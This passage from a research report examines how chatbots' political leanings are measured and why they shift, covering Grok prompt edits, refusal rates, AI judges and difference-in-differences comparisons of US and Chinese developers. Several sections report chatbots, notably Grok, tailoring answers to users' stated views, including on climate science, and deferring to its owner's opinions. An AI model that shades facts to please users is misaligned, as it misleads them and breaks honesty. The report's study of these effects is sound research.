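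The other instructions included writing at a ninth-grade level and not giving "the essay" a title. The blogger suspects that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for one side, though the effect of the title instruction on its own was within the margin of error.

The blogger opposes Trump's account of AI bias and used two AI judges, but one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the Post's reporter on 178 of 180 labels. Even in the replication, under a stricter reading of the answers to the remaining questions, 67% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, although only 10.5% took a solidly left position. Of Claude's answers, 81% were even-handed. The Post was therefore probably right that GPT-5.5 leans left and that Claude leans less, but its 80% figure comes mostly from the test conditions. Forcing a model to be brief shows which side it puts first, but the result may differ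 from what most users will read.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda's study tests whether a chatbot changes its answer to suit the user, which the other tests don't measure. His simulated users reveal their views, ask a question and then press twice for a direct answer. In July 2026 he ran 7,500 of these conversations with six AI systems, covering abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. Every system adapted to the user's taste in pizza, so the ones that refused to take sides on abortion were capable of adapting their answers.

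For Grok, he could also use his 250 earlier conversations about abortion with Grok 3, which xAI released five months before the order. Each conversation contains three answers, so there are 750 answers per release, 150 for each kind of user. The averages below exclude refusals and use a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| Simulated user | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: average |
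|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 34 | 9.24 | 44 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 44 | 5.05 | 22 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | – | 10 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 20 | 1.90 | 50 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 2 | 0.00 | 24 | 0.83 |

Grok 3 took a position in 100 of its 750 answers, and those 100 averaged 5.74. Grok 4.3 took a position in 150, with an average of 3.58. That is a move of more than two points towards restricting abortion. Many studies, however, count a refusal as a neutral 5:

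- Grok 3: (100 × 5.74 + 650 × 5) ÷ 750 = 5.10
- Grok 4.3: (150 × 3.58 + 600 × 5) ÷ 750 = 4.72

The drop shrinks from 2.16 points to 0.38 because at least 80% of the answers in each calculation are fives that the researcher supplied. More refusals pull a chatbot's average closer to the middle, whatever its actual answers are.

Leaving out refusals has its own drawback, because the average then depends on which users the chatbot answers. Liberal users received 78 of the 100 positions that Grok 3 took, but 66 of the 150 that Grok 4.3 took. If Grok 4.3 had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been about 4.45. So roughly 1.3 points of the drop come from different answers to the same kinds of users, and the other 0.9 from answering more conservatives.

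Grok 4.3 is more consistent than Grok 3 in one respect, since the gap between its answers to the most liberal and the most conservative users is less than half as wide. The gap narrowed because Grok 4.3 no longer gives strongly liberal users answers that match their views. It still gives strongly conservative users answers that match theirs, and does so more often than Grok 3 did, which is hard to reconcile with the order's demand for a nonpartisan tool. However, the comparison includes only two Grok 3 answers to strongly conservative users, and it doesn't show why xAI's model changed.

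The study is one of the few to test anything like the order's other principle, truth-seeking. When Grok 4.3 had no information about the user, its answers on climate change averaged 9.64 out of 10, where 10 is the scientific consensus. With strongly sceptical users they averaged 6.78, and a substantial minority of the answers called the warming mostly natural. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stayed above 9.8 with the same users. Timoneda had no earlier conversations on climate change, so it is unknown whether Grok 3's answers also varied with the user's views.

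The Post kept personalisation off, so its test measured the answers chatbots give without information about the user, not the answers that strongly liberal or strongly conservative users receive. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with the first group and 4.82 with the second.

### AI judges, questionnaires and forced choices

AI models did most of the scoring in these studies, and the choice of judge affects the result. Phan and colleagues had four models score the same answers. GPT-5.5's average was 57.2 when it judged itself, 57.6 with Claude as judge, 48.6 with Gemini and 46.2 with DeepSeek. That range is wider than the difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 ranked first among six commercial models when it was the judge and fourth with each of the other three judges. The comparison of releases is more reliable than the ranking of companies, because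 the same judge scored every release.

A judge may also misplace the political centre. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three AI judges score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer from -100 (right) to 100 (left). The balanced answer averaged 15.5. Seven of the eight models in their main test scored between about 25 and 39, so if the same error applied throughout, it would account for 40% to 60% of those models' measured lean. Such an error makes every release look further left than it is, but it largely cancels out when the same judge compares two releases.

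Very short answers are harder to score consistently. After the abortion questions, Timoneda's users asked whether people should have free access to guns, and Grok sometimes replied with just "Yes". GPT-5.5 scored that as 0, the most permissive position, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored it as 5. Grok clearly adapted its views on guns to what users had said about abortion according to GPT-5.5's scores, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance according to Claude's. The raw answers support GPT-5.5's result, since Grok replied with just "Yes" in 35% of its substantive answers to strongly anti-abortion users and never to users who supported abortion rights.

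Questionnaires don't need a judge, but a score near the centre can be similarly misleading. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave eight downloadable models the Political Compass, a popular online test with 62 statements to agree or disagree with. It tried 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and other details, and found that these choices strongly influenced where a model landed. In this design, random answers average out to the exact centre. Some of the smallest models landed near the centre, possibly because they barely responded to the content of the statements. Single runs are also noisy. Random answers would typically land about two points from the centre on the economic scale, which runs from -10 to 10, so a one-point difference between releases may be due to chance.

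Forced choices can instead exaggerate a lean. In the test of nearly 500 midterm races, which covered newer models than these studies did, Grok 4.7 nearly always recommended Republicans and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always recommended Democrats. A model with only a slight preference for one party can pick that party's candidate nearly every time if it has to name someone, so these consistent choices don't measure how strongly each model leans. Comparing these models with earlier releases would require using the same races and instructions.

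## Separating government pressure from other causes

Tests can show that a chatbot's politics changed, as they did for Grok, without showing why. Besides government pressure, possible causes include ordinary drift between versions, an owner's wishes, customers' preferences and training for another purpose. Some of the largest recorded shifts happened when no government had asked for one.

### Drift before any order

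The best-known example of drift comes from *"Turning right"?* (2025), in which Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu gave the Political Compass questionnaire to earlier and later 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They collected 3,000 responses from each model, used three accounts in case answers varied by user, left the randomness setting at its default and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones (Hedrih, *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, 2025). ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass, but the newer versions of both models were further right on economic and social questions. GPT-3.5 moved significantly more than GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*.

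OpenAI released these versions at least a year before Trump returned to office, so his purchasing order can't explain the shift. The actual cause is less clear. The researchers suggested different training data, adjusted filters, unintended effects of training, and learning from users, but they found no direct link to changes in the training data. Learning from users is also doubtful, because a model's weights don't change while people talk to it, so OpenAI would have had to train a new version on the conversations.

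With 3,000 responses per model, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a large sample doesn't correct the questionnaire's faults. Debevc and colleagues showed how much its results depend on wording and answer format, and Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found that it exaggerates the bias of GPT-3.5 in particular. Some of GPT-3.5's larger movement may therefore be a change in how it handles this kind of test. For comparison, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) ran the same questionnaire 100 times per model. On scales from -10 to 10, GPT-3.5 averaged -6.59 on economic questions and -6.07 on social ones, while GPT-4 averaged -5.40 and -4.73. The researchers considered these differences negligible, though each was more than a point.

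Refusal rates can change sharply between releases. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 1,506 questions from American opinion polls. GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of them in March 2023 but only 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed over the same three months, while repeated runs of a single version disagreed only 2.8% to 7% of the time. If a government had ordered chatbots to withhold opinions in May 2023, GPT-4's drop would have looked like an effect of the order.

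News events may also change chatbots' answers. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent", and Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers caution that the news did not necessarily cause these changes.

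Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe a similar case from their weekly tests. GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to its usual rate a week later. The bill restricted access to pills and placed no demands on chatbots. OpenAI may have become more cautious while the subject was in the news, or the timing may be a coincidence. Metaxa and Engler say their data can't prove a cause.

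Daily tests from autumn 2026 show how easily someone could blame the wrong event for a change in a chatbot's answers. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to score 40 presidential actions from -5 to 5, twice a day for 30 days, through the ordinary consumer apps. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. Its share of zero scores, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% on one setting and 14% on another, and words of doubt became about twice as common in its comments. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed. The shift ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it.

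Mistral's answers changed on 27 September and did not change back. The average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence dropped by about a point out of five. The French company's move to a new interface apparently caused the change, and may also have switched users to a different model. On 28 September, the US purchasing agency GSA issued its final AI clause. A researcher who had tested Mistral only in mid-September and mid-October could have credited the clause with making the chatbot more moderate.

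### What Musk wanted from Grok

The owner's wishes best explain Grok's shift in the summer of 2025. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so outsiders can date many of the edits. The timeline below draws on Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* for February, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) for May and early July, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* for the rest.

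| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | Known background |
|---|---|---|
| February | Not to name Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation | xAI blamed an employee and reversed it |
| May | Not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | None known |
| May | A warning about "white genocide" in South Africa | A staff member acted alone; xAI removed it |
| About 6 July | To assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if well supported | In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix |
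| By 8 July | Permission for "politically incorrect" claims removed | Grok had posted antisemitic remarks |
| 11 July | To be more independent and not trust mainstream media blindly | None known |
| 15 July | Permission for "politically incorrect" claims restored | None known |

To test the effect of these edits, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the instructions from different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the instructions of 16 May, Grok declined to choose, but with those of 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left,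 mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times that FlowingData (2025) quotes. Musk presumably didn't want that, so editing a system prompt is an imprecise way to change a model's politics, even for an owner who can do it overnight.

The Times also tested a business edition that runs without the system prompt's instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. This is unusually good evidence because it connects the July shift to the system prompt, making the prompt a better explanation than the fine-tuning that Brookings suggested. The order of events suggests that Musk prompted the change. He complained in public and promised a fix, xAI edited the prompt, and the answers changed, all before Trump signed the purchasing order on 23 July.

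Musk had held considerable power in the federal government earlier that year, which makes it harder to separate his influence as an owner from government pressure, though he had since fallen out with Trump. Published prompts are also an incomplete record, because an owner's opinions can influence answers without any instruction. The Decoder reported that when users asked Grok 4 about immigration, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first, although its published instructions did not tell it to. xAI said the model looked for the company's or Musk's opinions because it had none of its own. According to Willison (2025), the company then added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

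Timoneda measured a later change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but there is no comparable sequence of complaint, edit and retest for it. Musk's wishes and xAI's interest in federal contracts could both explain the change.

### What customers prefer

A company might also make its chatbot more neutral because customers prefer neutrality. The main evidence is the survey by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford that found a strong left slant in OpenAI's models and little in Google's. They showed 10,007 Americans anonymised answers from 24 models and asked them to compare the slant. The Dartmouth group reports in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

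The researchers then told the models to be neutral and repeated the exercise. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people found the new answers less slanted and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. On the death penalty, for example, an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that American states disagree. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, told Schaul (2026) in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party.

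The researchers published these results in May 2025, two months before Trump's order, so companies already had a commercial reason to do roughly what the order asked for. This makes it believable that OpenAI runs its bias tests for the reason it gives, users' trust. But the survey measured people's interest in using a model rather than their use of it, and the gain among Republicans was modest. People may rate a balanced answer highly in a survey and then return to the chatbot that agrees with them. Brookings cites other Stanford researchers who found that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs.

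Customer demand doesn't seem to have changed the chatbots much either. When The Washington Post tested them in June 2026, only Gemini usually gave both sides, and Hall was surprised that the other companies had not caught up. This result is also evidence against a strong effect of the order, since customers and the government were both asking for neutrality.

The two causes should have different effects, however. Customers' preferences should affect consumer apps, including those of companies that sell nothing to the federal government. The order should have its clearest effect in products for federal agencies and on the subjects it names, such as race and sex. An average score across all political topics can't distinguish between the two causes.

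### Side effects of other training

Developers can also change a model's politics while trying to improve something else. Faulborn and colleagues found that models lean further left after being trained to follow instructions. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training for truthfulness produced a left lean. A company that trained its model harder to meet the American order's truth-seeking principle might therefore move the model left and appear to violate the order's neutrality principle.

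Training a model to refuse less can also make its politics seem to shift. If a researcher scores refusals as neutral, a model that starts answering more questions seems to move away from the centre, even if its opinions stay the same. Meta's Llama 4 may be an example, because its refusals fell while the company was rebuilding its training to improve reasoning and coding. GPT-4's change in 2023 would have made it seem to move towards the centre.

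### Compliance before the rule

Anticipatory compliance is difficult to study because the change comes before the rule. The most detailed American evidence is two versions of Apple's internal guidelines for people who judge the answers of its AI system, Apple Intelligence, including about 200 who work for the contractor Transperfect in Barcelona. In September 2025, Politico published a comparison of the 2024 version with one from March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration and four months before his purchasing order. The newer version called for greater care with subjects that Trump had focused on, including diversity programmes, elections and vaccines, according to MobileSyrup (2025). 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* notes that the instructions about Trump himself had also changed.

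Apple and Transperfect denied any change of policy. AppleInsider considers the revision routine, because Apple updates these guidelines regularly. The documents are good evidence that Apple altered its post-training at a particular time, but they don't show why. Apple may have expected new rules or wanted to avoid public attacks from the president. A revision after an election would also be normal, since many facts about elections and office-holders had changed. No one seems to have published a test of how Apple's system answered political questions before and after March.

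If Apple's answers did change that spring, a researcher who compared June with August 2025 would miss the change and conclude that the order had no effect. They could instead start from autumn 2024, before the presidential election. But over a longer period, developers release more models, and owners and customers have more time to change what they want.

The idea of anticipatory compliance is also easy to abuse. OpenAI revised its rules in February 2025 and Meta announced its work on bias in April, both before the order. If changes before the order count as anticipation and later ones as compliance, no date could be evidence against government influence. A claim of anticipation therefore needs separate evidence that the company expected a particular demand. A public draft can help show this. In China, the government had circulated draft rules for four months when an app store removed ChatGPT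 apps shortly before the deadline.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed developers

Economists often deal with rival causes through a difference-in-differences comparison. In this case, it would take the change among developers exposed to a rule and subtract the change among developers not exposed to it:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general improvement in following instructions. The numbers below are invented and show the percentage of matched requests from left and right that chatbots treat evenly.

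| Developers | Six months before the rule | Just before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 66 | 70 | 82 |
| Unexposed | 67 | 68 | 75 |

The exposed developers gained 12 points from just before the rule to six months after it. The unexposed developers gained 7 points over the same period, so the estimated effect of the rule is 5 points. But the exposed developers had already begun to change while they waited for the rule. If the comparison starts six months before the rule, the gains are 16 and 8 points, and the estimated effect is 8. In this example, anticipatory compliance would have hidden 3 of the 8 points.

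The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier periods, but they need several measurements from before anyone expected the rule.

**Few developers are unexposed to government pressure.** All the large American companies sell or want to sell to the federal government, and Chinese companies face pressure from their own government. Mistral is the most obvious candidate for a comparison. But with five exposed developers and one unexposed, even a very large difference would be weak evidence. The usual check for such small groups is to calculate how often a gap at least as large would appear if the unexposed developer were picked at random. There are only six possible picks, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 6, or about 0.17.

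Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, where they compared types of request rather than dates. They measured how much more often four Chinese and four American models refused political requests than similarly sensitive non-political ones. This gap was 18.4 points larger for the Chinese models, but 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). When they left out two of the American models, the difference became -0.9 points.

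**The unexposed developers change for their own reasons.** Suppose a researcher had used Mistral to estimate the effect of GSA's clause on Claude Opus 5, with 28 September 2026 as the starting date. Excluding Claude's five unusual days, the size of its average score stayed about the same, while Mistral's shrank by 0.70. The formula gives 0 − (−0.70) = 0.70, so the clause would seem to have made Claude more opinionated. An unexposed company may also copy a competitor that has changed under pressure, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it is.

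The American terms came in five main steps between July 2025 and October 2026, and the Chinese ones in four between April 2023 and November 2025, so a measurement taken between two steps comes after one and before another. China also had few public chatbots when its measures began, which leaves little from before them to measure.

**Companies retire old models.** *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* reports that the ChatGPT of January 2023 scored 75% left-wing on one political quiz and the version of 1 March scored 16.9%. When the researchers tried to check the difference in May, the January version was no longer available. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, add that a measurement of bias may soon be out of date. Downloadable models such as Llama and DeepSeek's avoid this problem. For other models, the only remedy is to ask the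 same questions regularly and keep the answers, as Metaxa and Engler now do every week.

### Evidence that would be stronger

Since a clean comparison of developers is rarely possible, other kinds of evidence matter more:

- A dated prompt change, with the old and new text. Researchers can ask the same questions under both, as the Times did with Grok. It would be particularly telling if the new text repeated the wording of a government demand.
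- An internal document that gives a reason. Guidelines like Apple's show what a company altered and when. An email telling staff to revise them because of an expected order would also show why.
- A difference between a government edition and the consumer edition of the same model. An accident of training would affect both, while a contract term might affect only one. But if the two were identical, the company might have changed both to satisfy the government.
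- A shift limited to the subjects or languages that the government cares about. General caution should affect other sensitive subjects as well.
- A reversal after a demand ends. GSA dropped its neutrality duty in September 2026, and the budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. If a company's answers moved back after such a date, that would be hard to explain by customers or chance.

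### The same standard for China and the United States

DeepSeek's drop from 15 complete answers out of 50 in Chinese to 1 is the most striking change between two releases of a Chinese model. The size of the drop alone is no more proof of government pressure than GPT-4's much larger fall in response rate in 2023. The comparison with English is more informative, because the newer release was slightly more open in English than the old one. Using the English answers as the comparison group gives a difference-in-differences of more than 28 percentage points, which general caution can't explain. The English answers are not a truly unexposed group, because China's rules cover them too, but that would make the estimate too small.

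Experiments on what Chinese models refuse also provide evidence against some of the other possible causes. Liu and colleagues gave models identical political requests set in China, in a foreign country or in an invented place, and the Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They also resisted helping to organise crowds, even for peaceful demonstrations in support of the government. Earlier research found that the Chinese state's censorship of social media similarly targets collective action more than criticism. Customers seem unlikely to want this restriction in a chatbot, and training for mathematics or coding seems unlikely to produce it. However, Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data, design and developers' choices.

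There is also something close to internal evidence from China. The Hangzhou employee's account of failing the regulator's test and passing on the second attempt connects a state demand to an altered model, but it is anonymous and includes no answers from before and after the change. No similar account explains the difference between DeepSeek's earlier and later answers, and the company's growing business with local governments remains a possible commercial motive.

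The American evidence has similar gaps, and the measured changes are less consistent. The government's demand is public and companies have a clear reason to heed it, but the Center for AI Safety's scores moved in different directions at different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two months after the order, refused far more quiz questions than its predecessor. But refusals had also jumped in GPT-4 without any order, and there was no developer unexposed to the order to compare Claude with. Apple's guidelines have dates but no known effect on answers. Grok's edits have dates and measured effects, but the demand for them came from Musk rather than the government.

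These differences depend partly on what outsiders can examine. Anyone can still download both DeepSeek releases and test them again. The weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are private, as are most of the documents that vendors give to federal agencies. A change of the same size in an American model could therefore leave much less evidence.
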